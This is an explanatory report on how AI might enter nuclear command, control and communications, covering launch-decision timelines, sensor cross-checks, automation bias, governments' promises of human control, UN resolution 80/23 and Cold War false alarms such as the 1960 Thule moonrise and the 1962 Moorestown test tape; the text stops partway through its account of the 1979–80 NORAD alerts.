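# Trust in AI for nuclear and other weapons decisions, and the record of near misses

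## How nuclear launch decisions are made and where machines enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. The American system has more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists. The system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, two requirements that are in tension.

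Governments are bringing artificial intelligence into military analysis, targeting and the systems around nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some officials and analysts hope that AI will give leaders a clearer picture sooner. Others worry that people will trust it more than its reliability justifies. Both groups cite past false alarms and near misses. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A near miss is any event that could have led to nuclear use or a wrongful attack but did not. Many false alarms go no further than an analyst and hardly count as near misses.

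Almost everything public about the path from warning to launch concerns the United States. Russia and China publish far less about theirs.

### From satellite to launch order

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair describes the process minute by minute, starting when a Russian missile leaves the ground. Blair was a former missile launch officer who spent his later career arguing against fast launch. Within a minute of the missile's launch, an American infrared satellite detects the hot plume of its engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The data go at once to warning crews at NORAD (the joint US-Canadian air and missile warning command), at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and at the Pentagon war room. By minute 4, the crews must report whether their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat is none, medium or high. Medium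 or high confidence is enough to call the president.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president then holds an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, while the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. Blair says that advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time, and that those who do just listen unless the president asks for their views. The president alone then picks an option and proves his identity with a code, and the war room sends out an order about half the length of a tweet. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out that no one can call the missiles back if the warning turns out to be false.

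| Step | Land-based missile, about 30 minutes' flight | Submarine-launched missile, about 15 minutes' flight (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Crews report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| President and advisers join the call | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Briefing on the threat and the options | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| Ground radar confirms | 10–15 | some time before 15 |
| Latest decision that still lets silo missiles escape | about 17 | about 5–10 |
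| War room sends the order | 18–20 | 1–3 minutes after the decision |
| Silo missiles fire | 22–27 | before 15 |
| Warheads arrive | 27–30 | about 15 |

The middle column gives Blair's times. The right-hand column keeps his times for the crews but uses the 15-minute flight that the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives for missiles from submarines deployed far forward. This estimate is rough, and radar may well detect such a missile earlier than the longer flight would suggest. The Arms Control Association acknowledges that, on paper, the protocol leaves time for every step. That is barely true on the 30-minute timeline, and on the 15-minute one the president would have to decide while aides were still getting people on the line.

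Estimates of how long the president would have to deliberate vary. Blair's sequence leaves up to seven minutes between the briefing and the decision. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* says the president may get less than a minute of briefing and fewer than ten minutes to decide. Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best. These are outside estimates, and they probably differ mostly because they assume different times for crews to rule out a false alarm.

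In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) raise a serious objection to the idea that the process runs in a straight line from alarm to launch. They expect that officials would go back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do. Advisers would usually confer before anyone involved the president, and some of those calls would end when somebody recognised a false warning. They add that the president may take as long as he likes. These points are all true, but the last holds only if he is willing to lose the missiles in their silos.

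### Why launch on warning sets the clock

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. (Some writers say "launch under attack" for the same thing; others keep that phrase for a launch after the first detonations.) The reason for it is simple. A submarine can hide and a bomber can take off, but a missile in a silo can't move, so it leaves before the incoming warheads arrive or it may never leave. The deadline runs backwards from impact. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published, put the interval between a president's decision and the missiles' reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Take that off a thirty-minute flight, take off the minutes for detection and assessment, and a few are left over. Michael Hayden, a retired general, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", a remark that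 opens *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

*Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that the United States doesn't need the option to launch its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack, because most American warheads are now on submarines that no first strike could reach, and these are enough to preserve deterrence. Chambers and colleagues accept most of the premise. They note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and they expect strong pressure to use it only in a massive Russian strike that looked likely to succeed, which they call extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option, because Russian planners who can't count on destroying the missiles in their silos have one more reason not to attack.

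So the disagreement is mainly about how often a launch decision would face a deadline, rather than how short the deadline would be. For trust in machines, the length of the deadline matters more, because in the rare case where there is one, nobody would have time to examine the software and find out why it produced its output.

### Why two kinds of sensor

The main technical guard against a false alarm is a rule that American officials call dual phenomenology. They treat a warning as a viable threat only if two independent sources that work on different physical principles agree, typically an infrared satellite and a ground radar. The satellite detects heat and the radar detects objects in flight, so a glint of sunlight that might trigger a false warning from the satellite would not register on the radar.

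An example with invented error rates shows how much a second, independent sensor can reduce false alarms. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, so ten thousand launches a year is a reasonable round estimate. If the satellite system wrongly marks one harmless launch in a thousand as a threat, it will produce ten false alarms a year. If the radar independently makes the same mistake at the same rate, both will be wrong about the same launch roughly once a century.

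The calculation depends on the two checks being independent, and they may not be. Data from both sensors passes through the same computers, and an error there gets past both checks. In 1979 a test scenario got into the live American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced displays of a Soviet attack; neither fault lay in a satellite or a radar. Software that fuses the two streams of data adds another place where one error can defeat both checks. The Jamestown Foundation sees this risk in China, where interest in merging data from different sensors and optimism about AI's ability to tell real alarms from false ones could undermine the practice of keeping two separate checks.

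Timing is a second weakness. In Blair's sequence, the president hears his options at minute 9 or 10, but radar does not confirm the attack until between minutes 10 and 15. The rule therefore delays the formal assessment of an attack but not the phone call to the president. In *On the Precipice*, Peter Hays (2026; a different author from Hayes) likewise thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

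Hayes analyses a Strategic Command instruction from 2011, which later versions may have replaced. It describes how crews detect an event against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, determine whether a launch threatens American interests, and notify the command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders deliberately accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The same satellites also serve the nuclear system, and Hayes worries that an error tolerable in a regional war could enter that system.

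### Three technologies under one name

People in this debate say "AI" for at least three things.

Rule-based automation is software that follows rules people wrote, such as raising an alert when a signal exceeds a set value. An engineer can read the rules and, given time, find a mistake in them. In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to data. For example, it learns to recognise a missile plume from examples rather than from a written description. It may do this better than any written rule, but it can fail without warning when conditions differ from the examples, and even specialists often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on text. It answers questions and drafts assessments, and it typically fails by producing fluent statements that are false.

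Of these, only rule-based software ran in the warning computers of the Cold War incidents. Machine learning was already a research field, but there is no public evidence that warning crews in the 1970s or 1980s depended on it, and LLMs did not yet exist. The old false alarms are therefore direct evidence about rule-based software, hardware faults and people under pressure. They apply to machine learning only by analogy, and the analogy could overstate or understate its risks.

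Keeping the three apart also explains an apparent contradiction. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop said that AI is already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The workshop report counts "classic", rule-based programs as AI, and these have combined warning data for years. It says the United States is probably exploring machine learning, and leaves open whether anyone is considering generative systems, which include LLMs. Shanahan seems to mean the newer kinds.

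### Where an error could enter

Sensor processing comes first. A machine-learning classifier might mark an unfamiliar test launch as an attack, or miss a real one. Crews would receive the error as an event report and have about three minutes to state their confidence, and "medium" is enough to bring in the president. The workshop participants, who had rule-based software in mind, placed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline, at least for newer software, because every later step starts from that report.

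In intelligence fusion, AI influences launch decisions less directly, and its influence is harder to see. Analysts judge whether a warning is false partly by the state of the world, so a lone alarm is more likely to look like a glitch in a calm week than in a crisis. Suppose an analyst in a non-nuclear office uses an LLM to summarise Russian troop movements, and the summary overstates them. Another office then includes the summary in a broader assessment. By the time an alarm sounds, the leader believes that war is close and doesn't know that an LLM contributed to that belief. Shanahan considers this indirect influence a more immediate risk than people generally assume, and he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

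Option planning means preparing the options from which a president chooses. When time is shortest, the president would choose among plans drawn up in advance, with estimates of their consequences. If software underestimated civilian deaths, or gave a high probability that the other side would back down, the president would see the result as a figure in a briefing of about a minute. The workshop participants rated planning and decision support as higher-risk, and singled out programs that predict how an adversary will behave. Such predictions are hard to check because there is little real data on how leaders act in a nuclear war.

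AI could also help secure communications by checking who is speaking and whether a message is genuine. A system that is too strict might shut a real adviser out of the conference, leaving the president to decide with less advice, while one that is too lax might let in a forged report. People also make such mistakes without AI. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

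Launch authority differs in kind from the other four possibilities because software that held it could order a strike by itself, so an error could cause a launch without ever reaching a leader. Official promises mostly concern launch authority and leave the rest largely unaddressed.

Hays thinks a well-designed AI system could instead improve warning by sharpening the data, giving more people more time to confer. Workshop participants raised the same hope, along with the objection that quick analysis tends to encourage quick decisions.

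### Trust, overtrust and the human in the loop

Trust is hard to define as a feeling, so it helps to treat it as reliance, meaning how far people act on a machine's output without checking it. Reliability is how often that output is right in the situation at hand. Both can in principle be measured and compared. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Undertrust is relying on it less than its reliability warrants, as when a crew ignores a correct warning because the last ten were false.

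The phrase "in the situation at hand" matters because even an accurate sensor's alarms can often be false when real attacks are rare. The two sensors described earlier are each right about harmless launches 999 times in a thousand, and they are wrong together once a century. If a real surprise attack were also a once-a-century event, an alarm that both sensors confirmed would be as likely to be false as true. An officer who treated it as 99.9 per cent certain would be overtrusting the sensors.

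One cause of overtrust is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine fails to report. Shanahan expects it to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and stress, conditions that fairly describe minutes 4 to 17.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before anyone can use the weapon. Suppose an officer has to press a key before an alert goes up the chain of command. The system was right in all two hundred drills, but tonight it mistakenly reports three missiles with high confidence. The officer has two minutes to decide and can see only the system's own display. She presses the key. She has followed the procedure, but her judgement has added nothing to the machine's, because she had no second source to consult and had learned from the drills that looking for one was a waste of time. She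 might have caught the error with five more minutes and a radar feed that the software had not processed.

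## What governments have adopted and what they have promised

No nuclear-armed state publishes a full list of the software in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Outsiders infer what is there from the few systems that officials have confirmed, plans that commanders mention in speeches, the writings of each country's military specialists, and contracts. Some of these sources are much stronger evidence than others. A claim such as "Russia is putting AI into its nuclear forces" could rest on any of them, and finding out which often takes some research.

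What governments have promised is easier to study than what they have adopted, because they published the promises. In nearly all of them, governments commit to having a person decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### American systems and plans

Rule-based software has long been part of American early warning, but the role of machine learning and LLMs is less clear. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, wrote about the risks and benefits of AI in the nuclear chain of command. Two years later, Scharre and Depp (2026) told the magazine *War on the Rocks* that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, while the department focuses on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their one example of continuing work inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is cybersecurity. Software that looks for network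 intruders is only indirectly connected to the launch decision, but it could still do harm if it wrongly cut a healthy link during a crisis.

General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled tools to help leaders respond to complex situations when time is short. He added that AI must never make the decisions for them. Such software, known as decision support, sorts information or recommends options while a person decides. The speech is good evidence of a plan, and it fits the hope that AI could give leaders a clearer picture sooner, but it doesn't show that any crew has such a tool today.

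*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic after the American and Israeli bombing of Iran in 2026, gives a much more alarming reading. It focuses on "left of launch" operations, a Pentagon term for stopping an adversary's missiles before they leave the ground, whether by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. The article traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. In 2019, an official review of missile defence added attacks on launchers to the overall plan. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would see it that way whatever the Americans called it.

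The New Republic article's main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client, according to a trade publication that the article cites. The article concludes from these facts, and from the use of AI in Iran, that the same technology is on its way into the nuclear arsenal.

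The contract shows that the Air Force is buying prediction software, but it doesn't show that anyone has connected the software to nuclear command, and "strategic" can mean many things in procurement. Rhombus's product reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were right. The article suggests that this might be too low a score for starting a nuclear conflict, which seems fair, but the figure means little unless we know what the software was predicting. Suppose a missile regiment leaves its base on one day in twenty. A program that always predicted no departure would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every departure, while one that correctly predicted 78 per cent of the departure dates a month ahead would be extraordinary.

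Rhombus officials say their software identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear preparations, and that this helped calm a crisis with India. This is the company's account of its own product, so it deserves about as much weight as the article's inference in the opposite direction.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different uses of AI. Scharre and Depp discuss AI inside American nuclear operations, and their judgement on that question is better supported, although they are assessing a largely classified field from outside. The New Republic's main concern is AI that Americans direct at other countries' nuclear forces, and that work could advance quickly even while NC3 modernisation moves slowly. Shanahan, whom the article quotes, shares this concern. If one state could use AI to find and continuously track another's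 submarines and mobile launchers, the second state might lose confidence that enough of them would survive an attack.

### Perimeter

People most often cite Russia's Perimeter system as a precedent for launch by machine. The Soviet Union built it late in the Cold War to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership in Moscow. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand, and the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book of that name describes how it was meant to work.

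Senior leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, flashes and radiation, and whether the links to the military's General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders in flight to any remaining nuclear missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but, according to Hoffman, did not build it.

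Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, is rule-based automation with people at the last step. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known whether Russia has added machine learning since then.

Some people conclude that Perimeter makes a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning. This is a real advantage over launch on warning. Others conclude that it would leave a handful of junior officers, cut off from everyone above them, to decide on a nuclear war using only the system's output. If a sensor fault coincided with a communications failure in a tense week, they would be in much the same position as the officer with two minutes and one display.

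### China, India and the others

Most of the public evidence about China, and about anything newer than Perimeter in Russia, consists of what military writers think AI could do. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison of Chinese, Russian and American sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Chinese sources stress better strategic early warning and treat command decisions as a major area of interest. Russian sources describe AI as already supporting decisions in daily activities and combat management, and they discuss its value for planning retaliation. American sources call for better warning, attack assessment and decision-support technology.

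The comparison shows that specialists in all three countries are attracted to the same functions, early warning and advice to commanders, which come before the launch order. It is not a list of deployed systems. Even the Russian remark about present use concerns military management in general and may have nothing to do with nuclear forces. ORF adds that some Chinese experts have warned against trusting AI too much, so that worry isn't confined to the West.

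The same authors see little sign that India will move towards automation in NC3 in the short or medium term. They attribute this to politicians' firm control of nuclear weapons and the immaturity of India's defence AI industry. They also want India to upgrade its NC3 because its rivals may not hold back. Britain and France have published more about principles than about systems. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have disclosed so little that outsiders can infer almost nothing from their silence about AI in their nuclear forces.

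### The wording of the promises

The United States committed in the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from command authorities and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

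The 2022 U.S. posture review covers both actions that inform a decision and actions that carry it out. The 2024 law covers actions that carry out a decision but not those that inform it, and it adds a provision about communications. The law is narrower on this point but harder to drop, because a new administration can rewrite a posture review by itself.

Britain and France share the broader commitment to human "control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". They and the United States included it in a joint paper for a treaty conference in 2022, and Britain and France describe it as long-standing policy. Britain had also pledged in its defence AI strategy that year to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. That wording openly leaves room for AI in almost everything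 short of the decision.

China's commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes a White House statement in which the two leaders affirmed that the "decision to use nuclear weapons" must stay under human control. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point. The leaders also agreed on the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording does not rule out anything specific.

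This was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything about AI and nuclear weapons, and it came while their separate nuclear talks were stalled. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a step, call it valuable but warn that much work remains. The commitment is weak because each side published only its own account of a conversation, without definitions or any means of checking compliance, and neither account uses the word "informing".

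On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that India supports the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) also reports that he acknowledged "real questions" about AI in nuclear command and control. His wording is close to that of Biden and Xi, and neither covers what happens before the decision.

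By some counts, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control. Five of those promises, by the United States, Britain, France, China and India, can be traced to specific wording. The other two would have to be from among Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and the wording of any statement by them would need the same scrutiny.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, proposed by Mexico. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, title shortened), begins with a list of dangers that goes well beyond a machine firing missiles by itself and includes distorted decision-making, shorter times to respond, malfunction, intrusion, automation bias and hallucinations (fluent but false statements by an LLM).

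The resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. In the second, it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that control and oversight and stating that such systems will not autonomously start decisions on nuclear use. It also invites them to explain, as far as security allows, how they put those policies into practice. In the third, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. In the fourth, it places the subject on its agenda for 2026.

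The resolution's first paragraph goes further than any of the national promises because it covers the systems as a whole. On a natural reading, it would require human oversight of a warning satellite's classifier as well as of the launch order. However, the resolution doesn't define oversight, and the Assembly's resolutions on such matters don't legally bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

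The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that all the nuclear weapons states that did not oppose the resolution abstained. China therefore abstained, and so did India and Pakistan if "nuclear weapons states" means every state that has the weapons. Diplomats often use the term only for the five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

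| State | Public evidence of AI in NC3 | Promise of human control | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rule-based warning software in use; AI in NC3 cybersecurity in progress; decision-support tools planned | Policy of 2022, law of 2024, statement with China in 2024 | Against |
| Russia | Perimeter, which is rule-based; specialists discuss AI for retaliation planning | No specific wording traced | Against |
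| China | Specialists discuss AI for early warning and command | Statement with the United States in 2024 | Abstained |
| Britain | Very little | Covers informing and executing decisions | Against |
| France | Very little | Covers informing and executing decisions | Against |
| India | ORF sees little sign of automation | Statement at the UN in 2026 | Probably abstained |
| Pakistan | Very little | No specific wording traced | Probably abstained |
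| Israel | Very little | No specific wording traced | Against |
| North Korea | Very little | No specific wording traced | Against |

The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that quotes their own promises with approval, so a vote against it isn't enough to show that a government wants machines to decide.

Their reasons for voting against it are harder to establish. The American explanation that reports usually quote was about a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) records the American complaint that the companion text could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI, and the claim that settling AI's future at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*,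 infers that the American vote on the nuclear text came from the same outlook, which is probably right. ORF suggests instead that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that might restrict them later.

The British and French votes must reflect an objection to something in the nuclear text itself rather than to UN talks on AI in general, since neither country was among the five opponents or five abstainers on the companion resolution. Britain and France may have objected to the emphasis on disarmament. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" occurs four times in two pages, and governments that expect to keep their weapons for decades tend to resist texts built around that goal. The two governments may also have objected to the breadth of the first paragraph or the request to publish doctrine. The published text doesn't show which of these mattered most.

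Mennesson and Harjani still see the resolution as a useful basis for further talks. It secured a place on the agenda of the 2026 session, where India made its statement. It is unclear whether any government then introduced a successor resolution.

### The diplomacy of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, who meet about every five years to review it. At the conference that ended on 22 May 2026, the first draft of the final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. It also covered interference with command and control, and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, as when one satellite serves both. All of this was gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Softer language about discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies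 remained.

The conference then failed to adopt any document, for reasons unrelated to AI. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure chiefly to a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on and Iran refused to accept. They also report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing the number and importance of their weapons. It is plausible but unproven that these powers also had the human-control language removed, since Flatoff and Kimball do not mention AI and no public account names the delegation that asked for the cut.

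The deletion of the promise is more revealing than the conference's failure to adopt a text, because even without the Iranian dispute the adopted text would have lacked the promise. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, so even the original wording would not have covered several of the states whose intentions are hardest to judge.

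Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that states and outside organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June for the first talks under UN auspices on the wider subject of AI in the military domain. The companion resolution had called for an informal exchange of views, so the participants did not meet to negotiate commitments.

In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel does not limit what either country may build, but it could help in a nuclear crisis, for instance if one side needed to explain quickly that a drone or a cyber tool had acted without orders. Its value would depend on who answers, how fast, and whether the two governments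 count a faulty warning system as an AI incident.

On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full English text, whose four points concern reform of the UN, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration did not add Russia to the promise that the other two countries had already made, because it does not mention AI or human control. Those terms are also absent from the Russian version, which the news agency Interfax published as *Декларация глав России, Китая и США* (2026).

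The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump did bring up the subject that day, saying he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. His remark covered only two of the three leaders and didn't specify the guardrails, so it adds nothing to what Biden and Xi had agreed two years earlier. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could take up AI, since faulty warnings are a nuclear risk. But the leaders set no date for it, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply.

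### What human control covers

The wording that Biden and Xi agreed on covers launch authority but hardly touches sensor processing, intelligence fusion, option planning or communications. A president could have warning satellites that use a machine-learning classifier, a morning intelligence summary written by an LLM, and a list of military options ordered by a planning program. If the classifier reported an attack and he ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision to use nuclear weapons, as promised, but software would have shaped the information he relied on.

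The British, French and American formula covers more, because a classifier and an intelligence summary do inform a decision. At that stage the formula requires a person's involvement, which is easy to arrange. A warning crew that passes on the classifier's output is involved, even if the crew has no means of disagreeing with that output. The word "critical" also leaves some room for interpretation. An intelligence summary that an LLM helped to write weeks before the alarm would probably not count as critical.

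Perimeter shows that a promise of human control can also leave open which humans must have it. If Hoffman's account is right, unelected duty officers in a bunker would make the final choice, relying on a machine's finding that their superiors were dead. A state could operate such a system and still say truthfully that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American texts refer to decisions by the president, so they exclude this arrangement more clearly than the statement with China does.

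Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not cover left-of-launch operations, which aim to stop missiles before they are fired. Suppose software mistakes a mobile missile launcher's routine exercise for preparation to fire, and a commander orders a conventional air strike on the launcher. The other government sees an attack on its nuclear forces and has to decide whether to use its remaining missiles before it loses them. Its leaders may well launch, even though humans on both sides were in full control throughout.

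The promises were arguably never meant to do all this. Giving AI launch authority is the only use that would let a single software fault start a nuclear war without anyone having a chance to stop it, so ruling it out has some value, even if no government was planning it. Governments were probably willing to make the promise because it required them to give up little. Those that see real advantages in AI for warning and analysis will be slower to give up these uses, and the votes on resolution 80/23 are consistent with this.

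Broader promises would also be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but outsiders cannot see whether a classifier is running in a command centre or how far the crew relies on it. Non-nuclear states make this complaint, according to ORF. Some limits on decision support would still be useful without foreign inspection. A government could require every warning crew to have at least one sensor feed that the fusion software has not processed. It could also adopt Shanahan's proposal to label any assessment for nuclear planners that generative AI helped to write, and its own auditors could check compliance with both rules.

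## Nuclear false alarms and how each was recognised

When NORAD computers falsely reported large Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, American crews also had sensor feeds that those computers had not processed, which showed within minutes that the reports were wrong. The people on duty in four other well-known false alarms, in 1960, 1962, 1983 and 1995, had less evidence. Some considered whether an attack was plausible that day, and others had to wait to see whether anything exploded.

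The evidence is uneven. Memos to the president, a Senate report and several audits cover the 1979 and 1980 alarms. The 1962 alarm became widely known mainly because one political scientist went through military records. Most accounts of the 1983 Soviet alarm are based on interviews the duty officer gave years later. Historians also disagree about how close any of the six alarms came to a launch.

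### Moonrise at Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated that dozens of Soviet missiles were heading for North America. The warning put NORAD on its highest level of alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose account appears in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

The radar had picked up the moon, rising over Norway. A radar measures an object's distance by how long its echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away arrives after about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon, at 384,000 kilometres, takes about 2.6 seconds. By then a warning radar has sent out many more pulses. If the software matches each echo to the latest pulse, it will place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, about where a missile might be. This is the usual explanation for the Thule false alarm, and it implies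 a design fault, since the engineers had apparently not expected an echo from the moon.

No minute-by-minute record seems to be public. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader was. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations session, and Moscow seemed unlikely to start a nuclear war while he was there. No missiles landed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a formerly top-secret history of American warning systems, adds only that people quickly realised the report was false.

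Slemon was right to ask where Khrushchev was, but the answer was useful only because Khrushchev happened to be abroad. A second kind of sensor would have been a better check, but there wasn't one in 1960. The American infrared warning satellites came into service about a decade later.

By the usual account, engineers then changed the system to reject echoes from the moon. Repairs to rule-based software often correct only the known mistake, so the system can still misidentify other objects its designers didn't anticipate.

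### The test tape, October 1962

Two years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a single missile launched from Cuba. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October 1962, its operators told NORAD by voice line that the missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, describes this false warning in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The National Security Archive notes that false warnings during the crisis, some of them involving NORAD, remained almost unknown for many years.

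The operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. Overlapping radars that could have exposed the error were not working that morning, and the office that normally told radar crews when satellites would pass had other duties because of the crisis.

NORAD could do little in the few minutes left except pass on the warning and wait. At 9:02 nothing exploded near Tampa, and the Moorestown operators identified their mistake.

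Waiting is a reliable way to check a warning of one missile, because a single warhead on Florida could not have destroyed the American nuclear forces. Waiting is far riskier when the warning is of a mass attack on missile silos, which is why launch on warning exists.

It is unclear what the Air Force changed afterwards, but simulated attack data appeared on a live warning display again 17 years later, this time at NORAD headquarters.

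### Thousands of conferences

By the late 1970s the American system had satellites as well as radars, and a set procedure for talking a warning over. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describe three levels of conference call:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers compare what they see at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon war room, the war room's backup site, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles.
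- If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts the first steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference brings in the president.

In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 display conferences for routine reasons, such as a harmless heat source or a repositioned sensor, and 78 to evaluate something that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. They therefore evaluated a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980. Only four events over those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

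Two of the four were the well-known alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two had more typical causes.

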